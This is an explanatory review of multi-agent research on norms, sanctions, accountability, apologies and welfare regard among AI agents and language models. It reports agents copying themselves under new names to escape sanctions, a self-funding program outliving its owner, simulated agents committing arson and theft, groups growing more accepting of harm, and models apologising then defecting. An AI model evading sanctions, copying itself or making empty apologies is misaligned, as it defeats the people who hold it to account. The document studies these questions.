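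In a simulation by Köster and colleagues, agents moved around a grid collecting berries worth 4 points each. The berries came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, and from then on each berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then the agent might have eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one was poisonous. A social rule can overcome this difficulty. Köster and colleagues mention a custom in parts of Latin America of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but the people who follow the custom generally cannot explain it and say only that it is their tradition.

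Every agent could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Each population trained under one of three conditions. The first had no rule. The second made eating the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that all the others could see but it could not. Any agent that hit a marked offender with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark then disappeared. The third condition added a second taboo, which worked the same way but covered a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this a silly rule.

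An agent gains 15 points by hitting a marked target and loses 20 by hitting an unmarked one, so firing raises its expected score only if the target is marked more than 57% of the time. Eating a berry earns an agent 4 points and being punished loses it 35, so it does better to avoid a forbidden berry once more than about 11% of violations are punished, even if it doesn't know that the berry is harmful. That threshold is lower if another berry is close by.

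The agents had to learn these behaviours from the pixels they saw and the points they received. They could not learn to avoid forbidden berries until others punished reliably, and the others could not punish until they had learned to move, aim and recognise a mark. Köster and colleagues found that agents benefited when the poisonous berry was taboo. More surprisingly, adding the silly rule made them learn to punish and comply faster and more stably. The rule improved outcomes in the middle stages of training, which is evidence about how quickly a population learns. It does not show that a fully trained population is better off with pointless rules.

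The second taboo probably helps by giving agents more practice. If agents at first eat every colour equally often, one berry in 24 marks the eater when there is one taboo, and one in 12 when there are two. This doubles their opportunities to learn what a mark means and how to respond to it, and they can then apply the same skill to the important rule. The earlier paper *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) describes a different benefit. Its simulated agents already knew how to punish but were uncertain how many others would do so. Silly rules that placed little burden on agents gave them more chances to find out, and groups with many such rules were less likely to collapse after a false alarm that enforcement was weak.

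Köster and colleagues state that they did not model where the rules came from. The environment set which berries were taboo, detected every violation without error and marked the offender. It also rewarded correct punishment. Without that reward, firing the beam would only lose points, as it did in the condition with no rule, and agents would have little reason to learn to use it. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules but private individuals were responsible for enforcing them.

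The population added enforcement and compliance, each of which depended on the other. This is an effect of interaction, since a lone agent would never have learned to avoid the harmless berry. But it is only part of accountability, because the agents punished offenders without asking them for an explanation, and offenders had no means of giving one. An agent that had eaten a forbidden berry by mistake would have lost the same 35 points.

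### Learning the rules from public sanctions

If no lawspeaker announces the rules, agents have to work out what others disapprove of. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents that could observe every sanction in the population but otherwise learned separately, without sharing rewards or policies. They argue that this restriction is realistic because, when agents belong to different owners, sanctions may be the only information that everyone can see.

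Vinitsky and colleagues describe an agent with two special components, a classifier that sorts observed behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motivation to punish in agreement with the group. They report that norms emerged in populations containing this agent, and they examined the conditions under which these norms helped the group.

Together, the components can produce a feedback loop. Suppose that, early in training, a few agents happen to punish others for picking red berries. Agents that see this have classifiers that begin to predict disapproval of it. Because those agents are motivated to punish what the group disapproves of, they start punishing it too, which gives everyone's classifier more examples. The punishment can become a norm that no agent chose, and a different accident early in training might have led to a different norm.

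The designers therefore specified less of the norms' content than Köster and colleagues did, but more of the agents' psychology. They gave the agents no rules about which acts were wrong, but built in a wish to punish with the group, whereas Köster's agents punished because the environment rewarded them for it. An ordinary reward-seeking agent that saw the same public sanctions might conclude only that it should avoid being caught. Removing the classifier and the motive separately would show which of them the norms depend on.

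Agreement with the group also doesn't necessarily improve the group's welfare, since the same loop could stabilise a rule against sharing. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the norms only as potentially beneficial, and they studied a favourable condition in which every agent sees every sanction. In a real network of agents, many sanctions would be private, and each agent would learn from a different sample of them.

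Current language models have no such classifier, and they struggle with the task. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can infer a hidden norm through social interaction, then compares the rules they infer with the true one. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 34% of the inferred rules were correct or partly correct. Models often identified the main norm but added others that did not exist, frequently about which areas an agent should use or avoid. A model that enforced every rule it inferred would punish a good deal of permitted conduct.

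### What a deployed agent needs before others can hold it to account

Köster's agents could miss with the beam or hit an agent that had broken no rule, but offenders in their world were easy to identify and punish because they carried a visible mark, could not leave the field and could not hide their points. Deployed software guarantees none of this, so someone has to provide at least a record of what the agent did, an identity that lasts until the agent is judged, and something the agent can lose.

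Cranefield and Oren draw on a distinction between two older meanings of "account". A financial account is a record prepared to fixed standards, which an auditor can check. A narrative account is a story that explains or justifies what somebody did. Language models easily produce narrative accounts, so a forum needs auditable records to test them against.

For the agent that overran its slot on the laboratory equipment, the best evidence would come from the equipment's usage log, which the agent cannot edit. Records can also protect an agent. Cranefield and Oren note that accountability lets an agent point to mitigating circumstances. If the calendar had shown the wrong finishing time, the agent would need a copy of the entry as it appeared then, because someone may since have corrected it.

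**A lasting identity.** *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* uses "addressability" to mean that an entity has a stable name or location through which others can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. People are addressable through their bodies and identity papers, and companies through their registrations and headquarters. The paper suggests that an AI agent could register with a trusted authority or use a cryptographic address, a digital identity that only the holder of a secret key can use. It restricts the proposal to long-running agents that remember past interactions. A program that starts afresh for every request is a poor candidate because it may no longer exist when a complaint arrives.

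According to Cranefield and Oren's survey, elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year. Those who failed could be put on trial and exiled or executed. These threats carried weight because an official had only one life and one home city to lose. The closest things software has to lose are money and permissions. Whoever delegated a power to an agent can take it back, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that a court could seize the capital an agent uses to operate.

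An agent without assets can redo its work properly but cannot pay compensation, and a penalty will deter it only if the loss interferes with its goals. Köster's agents changed their behaviour because punishment directly reduced the reward they learned from. A language model with fixed weights receives no such signal while it works. Losing the right to book equipment, for example, can influence it only if it needs the equipment for a later task and considers that risk when it plans.

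Cranefield and Oren expect rational agents to prioritize tasks for which they are accountable. They also expect such agents to avoid a known drawback of accountability in people, who become more cautious and resist change when they expect to answer for the results. They attribute this drawback to human psychology, but their expectation is too optimistic because caution can also be a rational response to sanctions. Under the silly rule, the agents that learned best were the ones that avoided a harmless berry. If a forum punishes failures but never notices missed opportunities, a well-designed agent will learn to attempt less.

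### Agents that copy themselves

Copying an agent threatens both of the last two conditions. Suppose the laboratory bars the booking agent after its overrun, and a copy registers under another name the next morning. The sanction has had no effect, even though the laboratory's record is complete and its judgement is clear.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a trusting partner gets 5 points once, and retaliation then keeps it to 1 point a round. If it can return every round under a new name and find a partner who trusts strangers, it gets 5 points each time, while an established honest agent gets 3. Deducting more than 2 points for each new name would remove this advantage. Honest newcomers would lose those points too, but only once. The alternative is for everyone to distrust newcomers, which would also disadvantage honest ones.

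A cryptographic address can prove that the agent asking for a slot today holds the same key as the one that booked last week, but not that it has no other keys. To limit each agent to one name, the registering authority would have to tie the name to something scarce, such as a verified owner or a cash deposit. If a third party holds the deposit, an agent facing judgement can still copy its code and memory, but it cannot duplicate the money or quietly pass it to the copy.

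Copying also makes it unclear who should be held accountable. When an agent splits in two, both copies have the same weights and the same memories up to the split. If one then cheats and only that one is barred, the other remains, though it would probably have cheated in the same situation. Barring both looks unfair as punishment, because one of them did not cheat, but it may be sensible as prevention, much as a manufacturer recalls every car of a model when one has faulty brakes.

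*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* supports its proposal with a comparison from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, and nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. The paper suggests that courts could likewise "arrest" an agent's core software. But arrest works on a ship because it is valuable and can only be in one harbour at a time. The comparison suits the agent's capital much better than its code, because a court that impounds one copy of a program may leave the others running.

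If the agent has an owner whom a court can reach, sanctioning the owner avoids most of these difficulties. The paper mainly concerns cases where that is impossible, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. The program itself may then be all that is left to sanction, but nobody is there to stop it from copying itself. A court could still freeze its accounts or order the companies that rent it servers to cut it off.

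## Language models tested alone and in groups

The agents in the guilt models followed strategies that a programmer had written. With language models, researchers have to run the agents to see what they do. They either place the same model among different agents or test different models in the same setting. Recent experiments of this kind have used groups of two to 225 agents.

### A city where one agent's small gain costs its neighbours more

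In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) adapted a classic model of how people choose neighbourhoods. They placed 225 agents at random in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents. At each step an agent could stay or move to any block that was not full. A run ended once at least 90% of the agents had stayed put for three steps in a row.

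An agent's satisfaction, or utility, depended only on how full its block was. If *ρ* is the share of places taken, then:

utility = 2*ρ* when *ρ* is 0.5 or less

utility = 1.5 − *ρ* when *ρ* is more than 0.5

The ideal block is half full, with 25 residents who each get a utility of 1. There are just enough agents to half-fill all nine blocks, so the highest possible total utility is 225. Utility drops twice as fast below the ideal as above it, so a block slightly over 25 residents is better to live in than one equally far under. Agents therefore have a reason to leave blocks with fewer than 25 residents, although each departure lowers the utility of those who remain.

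Li and colleagues print the log of one such move by an agent running on o1-mini, an OpenAI model. Judging by the figures in the log, the agent left a block of 24 residents and became the 26th resident of another.

| | Agents | Utility before | Utility after | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The mover** | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | +0.02 |
| **Old neighbours** | 23 | 0.96 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| **New neighbours** | 25 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.50 |
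| **Everyone affected** | 49 | | | −1.40 |

The agent estimated the loss at 1.44, slightly more than the formula gives, and moved anyway because it valued its "personal satisfaction". An agent running on DeepSeek-R1 made the opposite trade, accepting a drop from 0.98 to 0.96 to raise the total by 1.40.

That sacrifice required very little concern for others. The mover lost 0.02 and the other residents gained 1.42 in total, so the move was worthwhile for any agent that gave their utility a weight *w* of more than about 0.014. Later in the o1-mini run, the agent faced a harder choice when one block was nearly empty. Moving there would have cut its own utility from 0.88 to 0.36 and raised the total by 0.40. It would have needed a weight of about 0.57 to accept, and it refused. The DeepSeek agent never faced such a choice, because its city had reached the ideal arrangement by the next step in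 its log.

### Six models with and without a message board

The agents received one of three prompts. All three included the formula for the agent's own reward, a "collective reward" equal to the sum of everyone's, and the last ten moves by other residents. The simplest prompt had no other social guidance. The middle one added that other residents had similar preferences, with instructions to think about what they might do and to consider both rewards when explaining a decision. The most detailed prompt also included instructions to plan for the long term and consider how the agent's own moves would influence others.

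In half the conditions, agents could also post on an anonymous message board and "like" each other's posts. After each step, the less popular half of the posts disappeared.

The table gives the results for the middle prompt. Welfare is the final total as a share of the best possible total. A move counts as altruistic if it raised the total without raising the mover's own utility.

| Model | Welfare, no board | Welfare, board | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, board |
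|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o1-mini** | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| **o3-mini** | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0% | 0% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0% | 22.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 53.8% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues divide the models into two types. They call the top three "adaptive egoists", which put themselves first but become more altruistic when they have a message board. The bottom three are "altruistic optimizers", which make sacrifices with or without a message board. On this reading, both the model and the setting affect behavior, and the two effects combine as they did for the invented models A and B.

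The difference between the models is the clearer result. With the same rules and no board, three models reached the ideal arrangement and three did not under each of the three prompts. A city with two of its nine blocks almost empty would have a welfare score of about 0.856.

The evidence for the board is weaker. The board hardly affected o3-mini, even though Li and colleagues class that model as adaptive. Qwen2.5-7B made altruistic moves more often with the board, but its moves that lowered the total without any loss to itself also rose, from 0% to 14.5%. The three models that already scored 1.000 had no room to improve.

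Even the gain for o1-mini may not reflect much altruism. The most popular message on its board was "Let's maintain balanced densities by staying in our current neighborhoods." Total welfare was 210.4 at the first step of the o1-mini log, or 0.935 of the maximum, and the city with the board finished at 0.934. The board may have worked mainly by persuading agents not to move, which kept the city roughly as it began. Without any board, welfare reached a similar 0.936 when Li and colleagues told o1-mini agents to plan ahead and consider their influence on others.

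The percentages may also be based on very few moves. For example, 7 moves out of 13 would give Gemini's 53.8%. Li and colleagues mention no repeat runs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to interpret the reasoning of all six models, including its own.

It is also unclear how spontaneous the altruism was, because every prompt told the agents about the collective reward, and a model may treat any formula in its instructions as something it is supposed to maximise. The natural test would be to remove the collective reward and see whether the sacrifices continue. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

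The experiment measures cooperation, including some that required a small personal sacrifice. It does not test empathy, because the agents could calculate each other's utility from a formula and did not need to respond to anyone's condition. It does not test accountability either. Li and colleagues compare the sacrifices to "strong reciprocity", which in behavioural economics includes making a personal sacrifice to punish people who break a norm, but their agents could not punish anyone. The board was also anonymous, so no agent had to answer for its posts.

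### Moral judgements before and after a discussion

When people discuss a moral dilemma in a group, they tend to become more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of many. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether language models do the same. They call a judgement utilitarian if it favours whatever produces the most welfare overall, even when that means breaking a moral rule.

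The experiment used six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. In the solo condition, one agent read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating.

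Ratings were higher in groups, by 0.31 overall on the log-odds scale. The increase was 0.59 for "personal" dilemmas, in which someone harms a victim directly, for instance by pushing one person to their death to save five. Ratings did not change significantly for "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that has the same result.

A shift of 0.59 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Suppose a solo agent rates an action 5 or above in 20% of trials, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. In a group, the odds would rise to about 0.45, or 31% of trials, and most ratings would still be below 5.

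All six models moved in the same direction in groups, with estimates ranging from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3. The results were less uniform on another set of dilemmas, which compared harmful actions with harmful failures to act. Qwen2.5 groups became less accepting of harmful actions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 groups became less accepting of harmful failures to act.

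The results don't fit the explanation that groups exaggerate what their members already think. The average solo ratings on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 to 3.56, all below the midpoint of 4, so exaggeration would have pushed the ratings down.

Another possibility is that agents talk each other into a conclusion that neither began with. This seems to have happened in a discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues reproduce in full, though it is only one example. The discussion concerns a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children to be killed, or else lose both. The first agent initially rated handing over a child at 2 and the second at 3. In each later turn, the agent speaking thanked the other for its thoughtful remarks, added another consideration, and either raised its rating or left it unchanged. Both had reached 6 by the end, and in private they gave 7 and 6.

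Even so, the experiment can't show that interaction caused the group members' ratings to rise. The solo agent answered once, whereas the group members had six rounds, much more text to build on and an instruction to agree. The experiment lacked a control, similar to the one Zheng and colleagues used, in which a single agent reconsiders the dilemma six times by itself. If that agent's ratings rose as much as the group's, the cause would be longer deliberation rather than interaction.

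Keshmirian and colleagues also looked for the reasoning behind the shift. They used a questionnaire that measures impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to use harm as a means to an end. They report that groups became more impartial across all models. But in their separate figures for each model, impartiality fell in five of the six, significantly in three, while acceptance of harm as a means rose significantly in five. Unless some of the signs are reversed, the groups look more tolerant of harm but not more impartial.

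Another set of dilemmas aimed to separate three influences: attention to consequences, respect for moral rules, and a preference for doing nothing. Earlier research found that only attention to consequences increased in human groups. The pooled results for the language models looked similar, but the individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of beneficial actions that broke a rule, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more accepting of some decisions with the worst outcomes. Several of these results only just reached statistical significance, so they are only tentative evidence of differences between models.

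Discussion also made the arguments less negative in tone. An automated classifier labelled 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments as mainly expressing disgust. However, Keshmirian and colleagues concluded that emotional language, a focus on harm and abstract wording did not explain the shift, although all three are linked to moral judgements in people.

These results do not directly measure empathy or accountability, because the agents judged imaginary people and did not have to help, harm or answer to each other. On its own, a higher rating could reflect either less concern for the victim or more concern for the people saved. The study does show that testing the safety of one agent may not reveal how readily a group of its copies would approve of harm.

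### The same society run ten times

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated society ten times from the same starting point, because two agents may form a friendship in one run that would never form again. The researchers work at Prior Computers, a company that has not released the simulation software.

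The society had 50 agents, all using one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. They had no task and did not have to talk to anyone. The runs differed only because the model's word choices are partly random, which in turn affected when agents acted.

In all ten runs, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled on a few. Alisch and colleagues recorded contact by the hour and called a pair "sustained" if it stayed in contact for seven hours in a row. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs per run became sustained. Each hour, a pair that had recently been in touch had a 57% chance of falling silent and about a 4% chance of becoming sustained. A pair that had fallen silent had about a 1% chance per hour of resuming contact.

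Twenty-three pairs of agents also became sustained in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Alisch and colleagues estimated the chance figure by shuffling who the partners were while keeping each agent's number of partners, because more sociable agents are more likely to form any given pair. Something about particular combinations of agents must have made them more likely to stay in touch, although most sustained pairs did not recur reliably.

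More general features of the society were steadier. Alisch and colleagues counted 32 of 37 measures as stable across runs. Their criterion is lenient, since a measure could pass with a standard deviation (typical spread) as large as 70% of its average, but most of the measures varied far less than that.

The agents' patterns of contact changed with the model. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, agents again settled on a few partners, but no pair recurred in four or more runs, though chance would have produced about two such pairs. In a single run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, each agent stayed in sustained contact with an average of 39 of its 49 possible partners, compared with about three for the original model. Agents also formed more sustained pairs when they had only the public feed. This is evidence that both the model and the setting affect whom agents stay in contact with, though the single runs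 are much weaker evidence than the repeated ones.

#### Emotional tone and lasting contact

One finding looks relevant to empathy. Pairs of agents were 1.24 times as likely as usual to last if both expressed similar emotions, and expressed them more strongly than most, during their first two hours of contact. Having similar personalities made little or no difference.

This resembles the mirroring involved in affective empathy, but the evidence doesn't show that the agents felt such empathy. Alisch and colleagues scored emotion by feeding the agents' messages into a different language model and examining its internal activity. They based the technique on the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, but here it measures the tone of a text, not the state of the agent that wrote it. Two agents can write in the same cheerful tone without either affecting the other.

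Emotional tone also barely improved Alisch and colleagues' predictions of which pairs would last once they had accounted for how much, and how evenly, each pair talked during its first contact. The ten Llama 4 Scout runs showed no link between tone and lasting contact.

#### Swapping personas and memories

The agents all had the same weights, so they differed only in their personas and memories. A persona is a standing instruction and so belongs to individual design, while a memory is largely a record of interaction. Alisch and colleagues swapped personas and memories between agents to find out how much each mattered.

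In a separate run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose answers to personality tests were far from everyone else's. They gave its memory to each of twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. In the reverse test, they combined the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory. Each change moved an agent's test answers about 60% of the way from ordinary to authoritarian, and the memory had a slightly larger effect.

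They also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents and let the society continue for a day. One of them sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 in an otherwise identical continuation without the swap. The other agent's regular partner stopped writing to it and began writing to the agent that now had its memories. An agent with the record of another's relationships can therefore take them up without having lived through them.

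This is direct evidence that a record of interaction can change behaviour as much as an instruction does. But it does not fully separate interaction from design, because each agent chooses what to write in its memory and its persona influences that choice. All twenty test pairs also used the same authoritarian agent as the donor, and a milder one might have had less effect.

The study measures contact between agents, not cooperation, empathy or accountability. The agents had no resources to share and no harm to answer for, and merely reading another agent's public post counted as contact. Alisch and colleagues think the agents may have narrowed their contact to a few partners because their world had no goals. Agents that needed each other's help would probably stay in contact with more partners.

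### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, a set of simulations by the startup Emergence AI, agents had to earn energy to stay alive and could commit arson, among other actions. The company ran a separate version on each of four models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and a fifth on a mixture of them. According to Fortune (2026), the Claude world had no crime over 15 days, while the Grok world had 183 crimes and all its agents died within four days.

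These results come from Emergence AI itself, which says that it ran each configuration "several times" and that each world behaved in broadly the same way every time, but does not give the number of runs. If the pattern did repeat, the choice of model had a large effect when the setting was held fixed. The simulations mostly measure cooperation and obedience to rules. The Grok world also shows that rules achieve little by themselves, since heise's *Research simulation* reports that its agents diligently passed laws that nobody obeyed.

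The mixed world could have shown whether a model's agents behave differently around other models' agents. heise reports more than 350 crimes there and few survivors, but a total doesn't show which agents committed them. Agents that behaved well among their own kind may have started committing crimes when placed with worse-behaved agents, or one model's agents may have committed nearly all the crimes. Telling these apart would require counting each model's crimes separately and comparing them with its record in a world without other models.

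A second version followed in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial with seven identical worlds, each running on different models. The company introduced phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted other agents' claims without checking them and voted to "kill" one of the group. This vote, like the punishing beam in Köster's simulation, is a sanction, which is only one part of accountability.

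## Apologies and care between language models

Two studies from November 2026 come closer to testing accountability and empathy than these simulated societies did. One looked at whether language models apologise after harming a partner and then behave better. The other looked at whether they consider another model's interests when that model has nothing to offer in return.

### When models apologise

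Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores were penalties, so lower was better. In the standard version, two cooperators got 2 each and two defectors got 6 each. If only one agent defected, it got 0 and its partner got 10. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection but kept the same dilemma.

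The two agents in a pair always ran on the same model. A prompt told each agent what it and its partner had done in an earlier round, though they had not actually played it. The agent then decided whether to apologise, in a message of up to 30 words, and picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness. Each agent saw what the other had decided and written. The trial ended after both chose whether to cooperate or defect in the next round.

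The experiments produced 8,640 records of such pairs. In 7,680 of them, the prompt also described an earlier round, including who had apologised after it. Ufeoshi and colleagues call this the memory condition, although the agents had not taken part in that round either. In the other 960, the prompt described no earlier round, and in half of those an agent could offer compensation with its apology.

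In the memory condition, Gemini apologised about 97 percentage points more often after its own defection than after its partner's. The difference was about 95 points for GPT-5.5 but only 14 for Claude. Mistral apologised 11 points more often when its partner had exploited it than when it had exploited its partner. Without the earlier round, Claude's difference rose to 37 points, while Mistral apologised in every trial of both kinds.

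GPT-5.5 and Gemini also apologised almost every time after mutual defection and rarely after mutual cooperation, so their apologies closely matched their own conduct. Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the version where both agents still received a penalty of 5. Perhaps it was expressing regret about a poor result, as people do when they say sorry to someone whose flight has been cancelled.

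Each agent decided whether to apologise before it saw anything from its partner in that trial, so the large differences between models must come from the models themselves rather than from their partners' behaviour.

The history described in the prompt also affected how often the models apologised, mostly for Claude. After its own defection, Claude apologised in about 70% of trials when, according to the prompt, both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23% when Claude alone had. After mutual defection, the figures were about 98% and 42%. Claude seems to have been reluctant to apologise again to a partner that had not apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their defections almost every time, whatever the history.

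Because the experimenters wrote the past interactions, these results measure dispositions, meaning how each model responds to a given situation. They cannot show a practice of apologising developing over time, because nothing an agent did in one trial affected the next. To observe that, an experimenter would have to let the agents play many rounds in which real apologies and the responses to them became part of the history.

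An advantage of describing the past is that every model faced every situation equally often. In free play, a model that hardly ever defected would have had little to apologise for. But it also means that some apologies may be for things the model would never have done.

### What the models did after apologising

An apology is only useful to the other party if it helps predict how the apologiser will behave next. The table shows what happened when an agent apologised, without compensation, for defecting against a partner that had cooperated. The figures combine trials with and without the described history.

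| Model | Apologising agent cooperated next | Partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, although their partners often defected in return. They might have cooperated just as often without apologising, but both models apologised for almost every defection, so there are hardly any trials without an apology for comparison.

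Claude's trials allow that comparison. After defecting, Claude cooperated in 73% of trials if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. Its partner also cooperated more often after an apology, in 76% of trials compared with 46%. But when Claude had cooperated and its partner had defected, Claude cooperated less often after apologising, in 48% of trials compared with 68%.

Mistral's apologies did not reliably predict cooperation. After mutual defection, it cooperated in about 49% of trials when it apologised and 94% when it did not. After its partner exploited it, it nearly always apologised but then cooperated only about 20% of the time. In 30 of those trials, the prompt described no earlier round. Both agents apologised and then defected in all 30.

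The reasons agents gave were no more reliable. After defecting against a cooperator, Claude and Mistral often said they were apologising to repair trust. In the memory condition, both Claude agents cooperated in about 74% of such trials. Both Mistral agents cooperated in about 23% and both defected in about half.

Some of these mismatches may come from confusion about the game. The prompts called the two choices option A and option B, and A always meant defection. Yet Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing A. In the trials with compensation, Claude apologised 13 times when it had cooperated, and mutual defection followed every time. In one of these cases, it suggested choosing A to reduce both agents' penalties, which would have raised them. An agent that mixes up the letters will apologise for cooperating and then defect while trying to make peace. Ufeoshi and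 colleagues list misreading of the payoffs among the possible explanations, and do not claim that the agents were deceptive. Swapping the letters in half the trials would show how much of the pattern depends on the labels.

An apparently broken promise can also look different when read alongside the partner's message. In one exchange, a Claude agent proposed that both choose B, while its partner proposed that both choose A. The first agent then chose A and the second chose B. Ufeoshi and colleagues correctly present the first agent's move as a mismatch between words and action. But each agent had done what the other proposed, so they may have failed to coordinate because both were trying to be accommodating.

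### Apologies with compensation

In the compensation trials, an apologising agent could take over some of its partner's penalty. For example, if a round left one agent with a penalty of 0 and the other with 10, a transfer of 5 would leave them with 5 each. One Gemini agent offered this, describing it as sharing the penalty equally to prove that it wanted both agents to cooperate. No model offered to take over any of the penalty unless it had defected.

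The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had defected against a cooperator. The last three columns include only trials in which it paid something.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Paying agent cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
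| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's trials give the best hint that payment can influence a partner. In the 22 trials where Gemini apologised without paying, it always cooperated, but its partner cooperated in only four. In the eight trials where Gemini paid, its partner always cooperated. Neither agent could see the other's message before writing its own, so the partner was probably reacting to something it received. That might have been the payment or the words that came with it. Gemini may also have paid more often in one version of the game than in another. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat all these comparisons as associations, because the agents chose when to pay.

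Claude's paid apologies were, if anything, followed by cooperation less often than its unpaid ones. Both agents cooperated after three of the 14 paid apologies and nine of the 16 unpaid ones, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

Mistral was the only model that also paid after mutual defection. It did so in all 30 trials, then defected again in 21 of them. It resembles the agents in the evolutionary models of guilt that accept a cost for wrongdoing but don't change their behavior. However, its payments may have meant less than they seem to, because after mutual defection both Mistral agents were in the same position and would usually both have paid, and equal payments cancel out.

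The payments didn't take away anything an agent could later have used. After the experimenters showed each pair its adjusted penalties, the trial ended with one more choice. The prompts described the game as repeated, so the agents may have treated the payments as real losses, but a stronger test would let the losses add up over many rounds.

The models also differed in how they treated a partner that had exploited them. In the compensation trials, Mistral defected in 59 of the 60 cases where its partner had done so, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in two. Two GPT-5.5 agents recover easily from a defection because one makes amends and the other forgives. The experiments did not mix models, so it is unknown how GPT-5.5 would fare with a Mistral partner. A forgiving agent might do badly against one that apologises, pays and defects again.

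These exchanges contain only part of the accountability relation. An agent can admit what it did and offer redress, and its partner can punish it by defecting in the next round. But the partner cannot ask questions or reject the explanation before passing judgement, and there is no record of conduct that the agent chose.

### Regard for another model's welfare

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied something closer to empathy. They did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake and regardless of their usefulness, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. The others need only be possible "welfare subjects", beings for whom things can go well or badly. The definition does not assume that language models are welfare subjects,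 which is an open question.

Someone with welfare regard may care about another's experiences or about whether the other gets what it wants. Cassel and colleagues did not try to separate these two concerns, because giving resources to a stuck agent could serve either. Welfare regard is also broader than affective empathy, because the helper's own state doesn't have to change.

They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3 and three of the models from the apology experiments (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven environments, with each model facing recipients from all five:

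- As a manager, the model assigned coding work to a subagent, which then received hostile comments from a reviewer. The manager could comfort the subagent or file a complaint.
- In three coworker environments, the model could give up resources that another agent needed. In one, it had filled a queue for shared computers and could pause or cancel its own jobs.
- As a peer, it read messages on a shared channel from an agent struggling with a difficult mathematical proof.
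- As a researcher, it received a request to build an experiment that might be bad for the model under study.
- As a monitor, it reviewed a conversation in which one agent treated another harshly, and could intervene.

Averaged across these settings, Claude showed apparent welfare regard 38% of the time and the other models between 27% and 32%. The ranking depends on which behaviours the average includes. Grok ranked second lowest overall, yet it was the most likely to give up places in the computing queue and, as a monitor, to intervene for a distressed subagent.

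Kind words and practical help often came from different models. Claude offered comfort more readily than resources, while GPT-5.5 did the opposite. Grok never comforted the peer with the difficult proof, but it gave up the most in the queue, so anyone judging the models by what they wrote would underestimate how much Grok helped. A partner that trusted Mistral's apologies would overestimate Mistral.

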